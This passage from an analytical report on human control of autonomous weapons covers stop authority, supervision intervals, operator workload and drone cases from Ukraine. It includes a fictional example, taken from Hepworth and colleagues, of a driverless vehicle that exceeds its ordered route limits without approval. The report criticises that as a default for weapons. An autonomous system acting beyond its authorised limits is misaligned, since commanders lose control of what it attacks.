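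Relying on the commander is compatible with shared control, because one commander can be in charge of an attack while other people do part of the legal work. Boulanin and colleagues cite Germany's 2020 submission to the UN expert group for both positions. The practical weakness of relying on the commander is that someone running several operations at once may be responsible for a weapon without being able to watch it.

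Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They understand control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They argue that such control fails when an enemy jams the link and that it loses the speed that forces want from autonomy. Their alternative extends mission command to allow machine subordinates. Under mission command, commanders set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to do the job.

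Their worked example is fictional and concerns a rescue, not an attack. A commander sends a wounded soldier to surgery on a driverless ground vehicle and picks one of three routes it offers. The orders put concealment ahead of speed and require a report if any change of route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, and takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

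Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as mission command working as intended, since it served the purpose of saving the soldier. Allowing a weapon to exceed its limits in this way would be a bad default, because the result may be an attack on people no commander authorized it to attack, rather than an ambulance arriving late. The Pentagon's rule that a weapon must stop or get further input when it can't stay within its limits is safer.

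The comparison with a human subordinate is also incomplete. In their survey of army doctrine, Hepworth and colleagues conclude that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that understanding a commander's intent applies only in some circumstances. They would hold the military unit accountable, which brings back the danger that no individual answers for an attack. The most useful part of their proposal is the form of the order, which states the purpose, the limits, and the events that require a report to the commander.

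American legislators have not chosen between the commander and the operator. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of "a human commander or operator" to exercise informed human agency. That includes understanding the context in which the weapon operates, through training and other means. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense act incorporates substantial parts of Kelly's bill. A unit would still have to decide what the commander does and what the operator does.

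### The people who build and approve the weapon

Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of military law, argues that as a weapon takes over judgments that soldiers used to make in battle, responsibility moves toward those who develop and approve it. A commander can study a map and a target but can't inspect how software distinguishes a rocket launcher from a fuel truck, and so has to rely on the people who built and tested the software.

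The argument is persuasive about the weapon's general performance but not about particular attacks. Engineers and reviewers don't know which street a unit will attack next year or how many civilians will be there, so they cannot judge whether the harm would be excessive. They can be responsible for whether the weapon performs as described under stated conditions, and the commander for whether those conditions hold at the time of the attack. To check this, the commander needs the test results in usable form, such as a list of the objects the software confuses and the weather in which its sensors fail.

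### A procedure for assigning the roles

The law allows these approaches to be combined. A sensible combination is to have a commander decide whether to use the weapon and give the person with the best current view the power to stop it. Staff, reviewers and engineers are accountable for the information they pass on. The following steps are recommended but not legally required.

1. **Name one person with authority to stop the weapon.** The order that authorizes the weapon should name this person for the whole period from activation to deactivation and state that stopping it needs no permission. Other people can have stop controls too, but one person must have the duty to watch. If nobody can stop the weapon after launch, the order should state this and name the person who can still cancel the launch.

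2. **Match authority to information.** Compare what the named person can see with the decisions the order assigns to that person. If something is missing, send the information to that person or move the decision to someone who has it.

3. **Write down what the supervisor is relying on.** Targeting staff should record which targets or areas they checked and when that check goes out of date. Reviewers should supply the conditions of their approval, and engineers the known failures.

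4. **Settle handovers.** The outgoing supervisor tells the incoming one the weapon's mode, its limits, the time left and any faults, and stays in charge until the incoming supervisor confirms. The same applies when control passes between units. If nobody takes over, the outgoing supervisor should stop the weapon from starting new engagements.

5. **Decide what happens when operator and commander disagree.** Either of them should be able to stop the weapon, but only the commander should be able to order it to resume, normally after hearing the operator's reason. This favors stopping, because a force can often attack later but can never undo an attack. An operator must still refuse an order to resume that is clearly unlawful.

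6. **Agree on authority before allies share a system.** The allies need to settle whose commander authorizes attacks, whose operator can stop them and which country's limits apply. NATO targeting already has to respect national caveats, as Ekelhof notes, which are limits that members place on the use of their own forces. The safest arrangement is to apply the strictest limits to the whole system and let each country withdraw its own weapons. If one country's sensors guide another's weapon, the people watching the sensors need a direct line to whoever can stop the weapon.

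The fifth step has risks. An operator who stops a weapon by mistake may leave troops unprotected, and a commander may be slow to reply. How serious these risks are depends on the weapon.

### A ship's defensive gun

For a gun such as the Phalanx, the captain, or an officer the captain delegates the decision to, should authorize automatic mode and set the conditions for leaving it. The sailor at the panel is the person most likely to react in time, so the sailor should have the authority to stop the gun without asking.

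Others in the combat information center may know something the sailor does not, such as that a friendly helicopter is returning. The crew therefore needs a short, agreed call that anyone can give and that obliges the sailor to stop the gun at once.

Disagreement is harder to manage here because wrongly stopping the gun can lead to the loss of the ship. The captain should be able to order the gun back into automatic mode immediately and hear the sailor's reason afterward. Sailors should hand over the panel when they expect no attack, and the outgoing sailor should stay until the incoming one has checked the mode.

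If an allied ship supplies the tracking data, the two crews also need to agree on what to do when their tracking pictures differ. The sailor on the ship with the gun should keep the power to stop the gun, since a request to another ship may take too long. The allied crew can warn that sailor but should not be able to switch the gun back on.

### A loitering munition sent at radars

It would be misleading to name the operator of a weapon such as the Harpy as its supervisor after launch, because the operator can no longer control it. The commander who authorizes the launch should answer for the choice of area, time and type of radar to attack. The operator has the last chance to stop the attack and needs to stay in contact with the targeting staff until launch, so that the operator can still cancel it in response to a late report.

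The targeting staff have more to do than they would for a fixed target. They must find out whether civilian air traffic radars or allied radars in the area send out similar signals, and how recent their information is. The legal adviser has to consider every place in the search area where the munition might strike, since the staff cannot identify a single point of impact. Engineers should already have told the unit which signals the weapon can mistake for the target's.

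People must also raise objections before launch, because no one can stop the munition afterward. If the operator has a report of a civilian radar that the commander has not seen, the operator should hold the launch while the staff check the report. If an ally has aircraft or radars nearby, its liaison officer needs the same power to hold the launch.

The operator of a munition with a working link, such as the Harop, can have authority to abort, and the order should state the last moment at which an abort still works. If another operator takes over during the flight, the unit must confirm that the new operator has both the picture and the abort control before the first operator leaves.

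### A drone group under one operator

When a brigade's drones reach a tank formation that has already scattered, the operator may be the first to notice the change. But letting the drones hunt single tanks over a wider area would change the targets and where the attack takes place, so that decision belongs to the commander who set the original limits. The operator should pause the attack while the commander decides and the staff check for civilians where the tanks have gone.

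The operator needs one command that pauses the whole group and another that stops a single drone. An operator who has only the group command and sees one drone turn toward a farmhouse must give up the entire attack to prevent that strike, and may hesitate.

If a second operator takes over part of the group, the handover must identify each drone. Otherwise each operator may assume that the other is watching a drone that goes wrong. If an ally contributed some of the drones, its officer should be able to withdraw those without ending the rest of the mission. These arrangements work only if the group is small enough for one person to follow.

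### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to reorganize how its forces buy and use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A four-star officer would lead it with "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of a military service such as the Army. Each service would also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

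*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo about the command. According to the memo, the project's leaders want the Pentagon to nominate a commander by January 7 and the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to bring the forces and industry together to build and sustain unmanned capabilities quickly and at low cost. That mission does not settle who would control drones during an operation or who could stop them.

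The plan may also change. The start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage is in doubt, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). Congress must authorize a new combatant command, although the project's leaders wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft defense act, contains a more detailed design for a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The bill would allow, but not require, the president to create it. Its commander would be responsible for training, doctrine and common standards, but could exercise operational control over forces in another combatant commander's area only if that commander transferred control or the defense secretary ordered it. The new command would also create units that worked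 under the regional commanders' operational control.

Under that design, a regional commander would normally keep authority over attacks, and the new command would mainly influence what operators learn and which weapons they get. It would also test robotic systems for combat use, and the secretary could let it buy limited quantities under contracts of up to $20 million. Combining those roles is risky, because a command that wants a drone in service would also judge whether the drone is good enough. The Pentagon's testing director would still oversee the programs on the director's own list.

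The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the US Air Force, opposed the Senate's proposal in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026). The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warned that a separate command could cut autonomous systems off from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight and complicate targeting and authority. The association has an interest in keeping drones with the Air Force, but the concern is reasonable. The bill's limit on operational control addresses much of it, but the exceptions would still let drones pass to a different chain of command during a campaign. An order transferring them would need to name who could authorize attacks and who could stop the weapons from then on.

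It would also need to name the headquarters precisely. US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America, set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command in April (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

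## Deciding how often a person must look, approve or renew

An order that names a supervisor should also state how often that person must act. Supervision follows four main patterns, and some weapons can work under more than one.

| Pattern | The person's task | If the person does nothing | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Approve every attack beforehand | The weapon does not attack | Phalanx in manual mode; South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun |
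| Continuous watch with a veto | Watch throughout and stop wrong attacks | The attack goes ahead | Phalanx in automatic mode; Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down rockets and shells |
| Renewal at intervals | Recheck the facts and extend the authorization | The weapon stops attacking when the period ends | No well-documented example |
| One authorization at launch | Fix the targets, area and time in advance | The attack goes ahead | Harpy; sensor-fuzed submunitions |

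A weapon's pattern of supervision can depend on how a force chooses to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, report that the SGR-A1 can fire by itself, but that its users do not seem to have activated that mode. They also describe the British Brimstone missile, which originally searched for targets by itself inside an area its operator had marked out. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance that would let a person select the target.

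Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes a projectile that releases two sensor-fuzed submunitions over a chosen area. Each detonates if its sensors detect an object that matches a stored target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can intervene after launch, so people exercise all control beforehand, when they program the profile, check the weather, calculate the trajectory and decide where to aim.

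Requiring renewal at intervals would follow from the US rule that a weapon must stop or get further input if it can't finish within its allotted time and area. A commander could authorize fifteen minutes of searching and have the operator request another fifteen. The weapon must stop by itself if the request goes unanswered, since otherwise people could stop it but it wouldn't need their approval to continue.

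A person who approves each engagement can still be approving several targets at once. In a UN transcript, the chair of the UN expert group makes much the same distinction as the US definition. A formation that people have identified counts as a "specific group of targets", but a class of targets from which the weapon picks individual objects does not.

### What Article 57 demands over time

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, and to cancel or suspend an attack once a problem "becomes apparent". The article sets no interval for either duty.

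Boulanin and colleagues found in 2021 that governments and experts read these duties in two ways. Some infer that somebody must supervise the weapon directly and be able to call off its attacks. They reason that constant care means assessing the attack for as long as the weapon operates. Others reply that the law requires only precautions that are practicable in the circumstances, and that a general duty to supervise could outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed.

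Fire-and-forget missiles are a good argument against a rule with no exceptions, but a much weaker argument for exempting a weapon that searches for hours. Most of these missiles go to a target that a person has already picked, and little can change during a short flight.

A force must cancel an attack when the need to do so "becomes apparent". The more sensible reading of those words is that the force must keep looking where it feasibly can and, where it cannot, must choose targets, places and times that make a need to cancel unlikely. Otherwise it could escape the duty by not looking, because nothing is likely to become apparent if nobody is watching. That would be hard to reconcile with constant care.

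How long the duties last depends on when an attack begins and ends, which the protocol leaves open. An attack with an autonomous weapon might begin when someone activates it, when it identifies a possible target or when it selects one. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) choose activation in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They reason that from then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On that view, a munition that searches for four hours is carrying out a four-hour attack, and the duty to cancel applies throughout. If the attack begins only at selection, the duty might cover just the last few seconds, when cancelling is least useful. It is safer to plan supervision as if the attack begins at activation.

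The start and end of an attack also matter when a weapon pauses or gets new instructions. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a new attack presumably needs new legal assessments, whereas a suspended attack that resumes may not. If an operator changes the target profile partway through, it is hard to tell whether a new attack has begun. A unit can avoid having to decide by repeating its checks whenever someone changes the target type, area or end time, and after any pause long enough for the situation to have changed.

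Governments have said little about how old an assessment may be. The prevailing view seems to be that the more changeable and populated a place is, the closer in time the assessment must be to the use of force. In 2020 the chair of the UN expert group noted a view among states that human judgment should be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". The law therefore requires a supervisor to ask whether the facts behind an authorization still hold, but sets no specific time limit.

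### From "timely" intervention to supervision "at all times"

Proposals for new rules differ widely on how often a person must supervise. Musco Eklund compared the main proposals as they stood in 2020. The Red Cross, Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, used relative terms such as "sufficient time" and "timely intervention". The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons wanted people to be able to intervene "at any point in time". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted direct control and supervision "at all times".

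Sweden objected that requiring constant control would rule out weapons that many forces have used for years without controversy, including some that nobody can call off after launch. Sensor-fuzed submunitions, for example, would not meet the requirement. Long use does not make a weapon acceptable, but Sweden's objection shows that the requirement would ban far more than the new weapons that prompted the debate.

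"At all times" is also a poor instruction for a crew. Taken literally, it makes every radio dropout a violation, even when a drone is crossing empty sea on its way to the target area. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision at this stage than when it is armed and searching. A unit could also comply by seating someone in front of a screen for eight hours, even though attention fades during a long watch.

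A requirement for "timely" supervision is weak because almost anyone can claim to have met it. Suppose a drone searches a coast road for four hours and a line of buses arrives in the third hour. The check before launch came too early to protect the buses, but the unit's lawyer could still call it timely for the attack as a whole. A useful order would replace "timely" with a deadline. For example, it might require the weapon to report each target it selects, then give the operator a stated number of seconds to stop it before it fires.

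In September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had authorized earlier.

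Türkiye's reading does not bind other governments. Türkiye also says it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has no treaty obligation to carry out the duties in Article 57. Its reading on this point is still reasonable, because governments drafting rules for autonomous weapons presumably expect some of these weapons to remain lawful. Rejecting constant control does not settle whether someone must watch the weapon, renew its authorization or be able to stop it.

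### Control levels by weapon and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, try to avoid both extremes. They argue that no single rule suits every weapon, and so they vary the human role with the weapon's mission, its surroundings and the way it works. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
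2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after planning or activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Anything lower needs an exception that governments have agreed internationally for specific weapons and uses.

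Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 when people have already chosen and mapped the target, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. They would also accept it in places such as deserts and the high seas, if civilians are absent. They reserve level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS. Loitering, swarming and decision-making that the software has learned make a weapon harder to predict, so they always count in favor of levels 1 and 2.

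Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 5 only if the limits on time and space are so tight that every targeting decision clearly traces back to a person. For example, if a person orders a salvo of advanced missiles to destroy one particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide up the targets among themselves, they treat the attack as level 1 because the person has in effect chosen every tank. They do not extend this to a Brimstone missile searching a box, even though its operator must believe that the box contains valid targets.

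The scheme is useful because it makes planners consider the place as well as the weapon, but it helps less when the two suggest different levels. For a loitering munition over open sea, the empty surroundings suggest level 3, while the loitering suggests level 1 or 2. The scheme also has no level for periodic renewal, which might suit that case best. Governments that decide by consensus would take a long time to agree on exceptions weapon by weapon, although a unit could use the same questions in its own planning now.

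A high level on the scale also guarantees little if, as Boulanin and colleagues warn, people only rubber-stamp the software's choice.

### How far limits can replace watching

A commander who cannot keep someone watching can restrict the attack instead. The SIPRI and Red Cross study covers three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, such as its target types, operating time and area; limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision by someone who can intervene. The study concludes that limits can partly replace supervision, but that most foreseeable uses need all three.

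Limits on target type work best for things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, because their status won't change before the weapon reaches them. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a military advantage, and a weapon programmed to recognize bridges cannot detect when that advantage has ended. These limits work even less well for people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within moments. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect attacks on people to need a human supervisor, or human selection of the target, in all circumstances. For weapons aimed at objects, they accept that supervision may be unnecessary in a few narrow cases, where the other limits keep protected people and objects out of danger.

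Landmines show how badly limits can fail without supervision. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences, warning signs and landmarks. These did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Because a mine can stay active for years, this evidence is strongest against weapons that have no end time.

These conclusions are expert judgments, informed by a two-day workshop in 2019 where participants varied the weapon, target and setting in fictional scenarios. The study does not measure how much less a person needs to watch when a given limit is in place. It also describes all existing autonomous weapons as operating under direct human supervision, which is not true of sensor-fuzed submunitions, or of mines as the study itself describes them.

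### How quickly an authorization goes out of date

Boulanin and colleagues note that the longer a weapon operates, the greater the risk that the situation around it will change. A simple model can turn this into an interval. Suppose that changes serious enough to undermine an authorization arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that at least one has arrived after *T* hours is

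1 − e^(−*rT*)

This follows from dividing the period into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about *rT*/*n*, so the chance of no change in the whole period is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rT*), so the chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−*rT*).

The rates in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Average time between changes | Out of date after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | Renewal interval for a 5% ceiling |
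|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (*r* = 0.05) | 1% | 5% | 18% | 62 minutes |
| 2 hours (*r* = 0.5) | 8% | 39% | 86% | 6 minutes |
| 12 minutes (*r* = 5) | 57% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 37 seconds |

The last column applies to a commander who accepts at most a 5 percent chance that the authorization is out of date. The exact interval for a ceiling *p* is −ln(1 − *p*)/*r*. For low ceilings, multiplying the ceiling by the average time between changes is accurate enough. If changes come every two hours on average, for example, a 5 percent ceiling gives an interval of about six minutes.

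The percentages are for the end of each period, when the authorization is oldest. With one change every two hours and a renewal every hour, an attack at a random moment has about a 21 percent chance of relying on an outdated authorization, compared with 39 percent for an attack just before renewal.

Suppose, in the same model, that a watcher immediately notices nine out of ten changes and stops the weapon each time. Only the missed changes then matter, and they occur on average once every 20 hours instead of every two. The chance of an unnoticed change within an hour falls from 39 to 5 percent.

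#### Where the model fails

The model assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but real changes cluster. A road may be empty at night and full of commuters at seven, and the weapon's first strike may bring rescuers to the scene. A unit should therefore renew the authorization after each strike and before any predictable change, even if the scheduled renewal is not yet due.

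The model also assumes that a single change invalidates the authorization and never reverses, so it overstates the effect of trivial or brief changes, such as a civilian car that passes through in a minute. An out-of-date authorization also doesn't always lead to a wrongful attack, because the weapon may find nothing to strike.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every renewal is a perfect check on current information. If the staff renew an authorization using images that are 20 minutes old, and the situation changes every two hours on average, there is a 15 percent chance that the authorization is already out of date when they renew it. No renewal schedule can lower that chance to 5 percent, so the unit needs fresher images or a smaller area.

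The hardest number to find is how often the situation changes enough to make staff reconsider an attack. Staff can estimate this rate by watching the area beforehand at the same time of day and counting such changes. Seeing none doesn't prove that the rate is low. Even if changes came at 0.3 per hour, staff would have a 5 percent chance of seeing none in ten hours, and that rate calls for renewal about every ten minutes. Earlier counts are of little use if an enemy deliberately moves vehicles among civilians once the attack starts.

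Despite these problems, the calculation can expose an unrealistic plan. If a commander proposes a four-hour authorization over a busy road, staying under a 5 percent ceiling would require important changes to occur less than about once every three days.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Frequent checks take up an operator's time, and one operator may have several weapons to check. Robotics researchers use a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can run acceptably without human attention, to estimate how many robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the example of a simple robot that drives in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The same robot needs help sooner when the obstacles are closer together. A neglect time measured in open desert is therefore a poor guide to the neglect time in a town.

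The number of robots one person can run is called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot. Suppose a drone can run unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. After dealing with one drone, the operator has time to serve six others before the first needs help again, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is seven.

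Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this leaves out the time drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

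If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulated mission against enemy air defenses. Each operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that already had routes and targets. Operators monitored the drones' progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and in some cases armed and fired the weapons by hand. Accounting for waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by as much as 67 percent.

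The cut was 36 percent even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, an arrangement close to a continuous watch with a veto. Such a system should relieve the operator of most queues, but it can't make the operator notice a problem, and failure to notice was the main source of delay across the experiment.

#### Why the formula gives a ceiling

Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular person can manage. An operator running seven drones in the first example would be busy for every second of each 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five drones would take 71 percent of the operator's time, so four is a more realistic number, even without counting any waiting time.

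Adding drones also makes each one harder to handle. Olsen and Goodrich explain that the operator has to remember what every robot is doing, so interaction takes more effort as the number grows. An operator who distrusts a robot also steps in sooner. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person could control from one to twelve aircraft, depending partly on how much the aircraft did by themselves.

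Fan-out also works best when drones need attention at different times, but drones in an attack often reach the target area together. If ten drones report a target at once and each report takes 20 seconds to check, the last drone waits three minutes for its check to begin. The unit could stagger the drones' arrival, or have each drone hold its fire until someone answers.

In robotics, neglect time usually ends when the robot stops making enough progress on its task. This is a more basic problem for weapons, because a drone flying quickly and accurately toward the wrong truck would still count as making progress. A weapon's neglect time has to end when its authorization can no longer be relied on, even if the drone is working properly.

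#### Field trials and recent research

Running a large swarm can take several people, although trials can give the impression that one person now runs all the drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in OFFSET, a swarm program of the US military research agency DARPA. Over five large field experiments with air and ground robots, the team settled on five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator who turned the mission plan into tactics for the swarm, a "health engineer" who could help with individual robots and errors, a field operations officer and support staff.

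Some of those people were there to change batteries or keep the test safe, which was needed because it was an experiment. Even so, dividing the number of robots by one operator would overstate what that person did alone. The operator also gave instructions through group tactics, which let one person direct a large swarm. This does not require looking at each robot's target, so it is weak evidence that one person could judge dozens of attacks.

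Newer research still treats attention as a central limit. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, reports that operators of larger fleets must keep switching between individual drones and the overall mission, which can increase their workload and make them lose track of the situation. Many existing displays make this problem worse by splitting information among separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. A better display could shorten each check, but a unit would need to measure the improvement with its own operators before giving them more drones.

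#### Setting the interval and the crew together

A unit can combine the two calculations by using the renewal interval as the neglect time. With one important change every two hours and a 5 percent ceiling, each weapon needs a check about every six minutes. If a check takes one minute, the fan-out is seven. If it takes three minutes because the operator has to study live video and ask the targeting staff about it, the fan-out is three. On a busy road with a change every 12 minutes, the interval is 37 seconds, so a one-minute check leaves no time for a second weapon. Having a person approve each engagement would be simpler and safer there.

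These numbers are starting points for a rehearsal. The unit should time real checks on its own equipment, include several alerts at once and keep the operator's workload well below 70 percent so that the operator can handle surprises. If the crew cannot keep up, the commander should launch fewer weapons, add operators or reduce the area. Lengthening the interval would also help the crew keep up, but more attacks would then rely on facts that nobody had checked recently.

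## Supervising when there are only seconds, or no link

A unit can give its operator more time for each check by launching fewer weapons, but only when it sets the pace of the fight. A crew under missile attack cannot slow the missile, and an operator whose radio link has failed cannot check anything. Every human check takes time, and that delay may let a target escape when a force is attacking, but can get its own people killed when it is defending itself.

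### A time budget for missile defense

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, slightly below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 67 seconds. Tracking it takes 10 seconds and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, which leaves the crew 42 seconds. That is enough time for five steps of 8 seconds each: confirming that the object is a missile, ruling out a friendly aircraft, choosing a weapon, getting the captain's permission and firing.

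At 900 meters per second, the missile arrives in 22 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take 25, so nobody has time to decide. Faster software would not save the ship either, because the interceptor would be late even if it launched the moment tracking ended. The ship would need earlier detection or a weapon that reaches the missile sooner, such as a close-range gun.

The general formula is

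time for people = detection distance ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

With the same tracking and flight times, it gives these results:

| Missile speed | Detected at 10 km | Detected at 20 km | Detected at 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 8 seconds (one decision) | 42 seconds (five) | 75 seconds (nine) |
| 600 m/s | None | 8 seconds (one) | 25 seconds (three) |
| 900 m/s | None | None | 8 seconds (one) |

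The times for tracking, flight and decisions are illustrative, and the estimate of available time is generous because it lets the interceptor hit the missile right beside the ship, where the wreckage could still do damage. A crew that wants time for a second interceptor after a miss must set aside another 15 seconds, which leaves time for three decisions instead of five. If three missiles arrive together, the crew has 42 seconds for all of them.

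### The close call of the USS Gravely

On January 30, 2024, a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* quotes Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles per hour and was about four seconds from impact.

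At that speed a missile covers a mile in six seconds, so either the distance or the time is a little off. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 kilometers per hour for Houthi cruise missiles of this kind, or about five seconds for the last mile. By any of these figures, the crew didn't have enough time left for even one 8-second decision.

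CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (2024) reports that US warships had shot down Houthi missiles at eight miles or more earlier in the campaign. A 600-mile-per-hour missile covers that distance in 48 seconds. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defense official confirmed the close call but would not explain why longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that it may have flown so low that the ship detected it late.

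Public accounts do not establish whether the gun was in automatic mode. A sailor who was already watching the panel might have managed to fire it by hand, but could not have investigated what the object was. Someone had to have determined beforehand whether friendly aircraft were nearby and whether to expect an attack.

The Gravely's engagement is good evidence that some attacks leave no time for a decision, but it was an exception. US ships had defeated dozens of earlier attacks at longer range, where crews had more time. Military Times noted, based on US Central Command's statements, that the ships had also mostly faced one or two targets at a time. Van Tol cautioned that no one yet knew how crews would handle salvos in a more complex attack.

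### Jamming and the Russian V2U

When a radio link fails, a supervisor may have plenty of time to stop an attack but no way to do it. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's links so heavily that both sides have built drones that can finish an attack on their own.

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the drone can use AI to search for and select targets, and that it probably navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored images. It also carried a modem that let an operator fly it manually.

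Some later V2Us had no modem. Mezha reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, had found at least three such drones by September 2025. Bondar (2026) reports the same change in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no external communications. But in February 2026 Beskrestnov found a V2U with a new type of modem, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Russia therefore seems to use versions with and without a link.

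A missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could stop those drones after launch, but weaker evidence about who chose the targets, because a drone without a link can also fly to a building its users picked beforehand. Bondar concludes from recovered parts and software and the drones' behavior that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. That seems right, although much of the evidence comes from Beskrestnov and Ukrainian intelligence, who have examined the wreckage but belong to one side of the war.

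The most alarming incident was in May 2025, when, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. They formed a circle before they dived. If the software chose those targets, it either could not distinguish civilians from soldiers or had settings that treated civilian vehicles as military ones. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack.

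Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes the view that Russian drones can pursue a target, but an operator still has to choose it. This is true of early versions of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Its operator locks it onto a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues the attack. Bondar notes that it follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognizing what the object is. It would therefore continue the attack even if a bus pulled up beside the target.

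Russia may have gone further since then. In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that Russia had put AI on the Molniya across the entire front line, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He described AI-driven drones that can fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse they detect. A drone used that way is an autonomous weapon, because its user has chosen a type of target but no particular building.

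### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

In most Ukrainian attacks, a person still chooses the target. Pilots fly the drones by hand until software takes over for the last stretch, Valle reported in June in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026). Trench Art dates the large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Ukrainian defense ministry describes a similar switch to autonomous control for its long-range drones' final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026).

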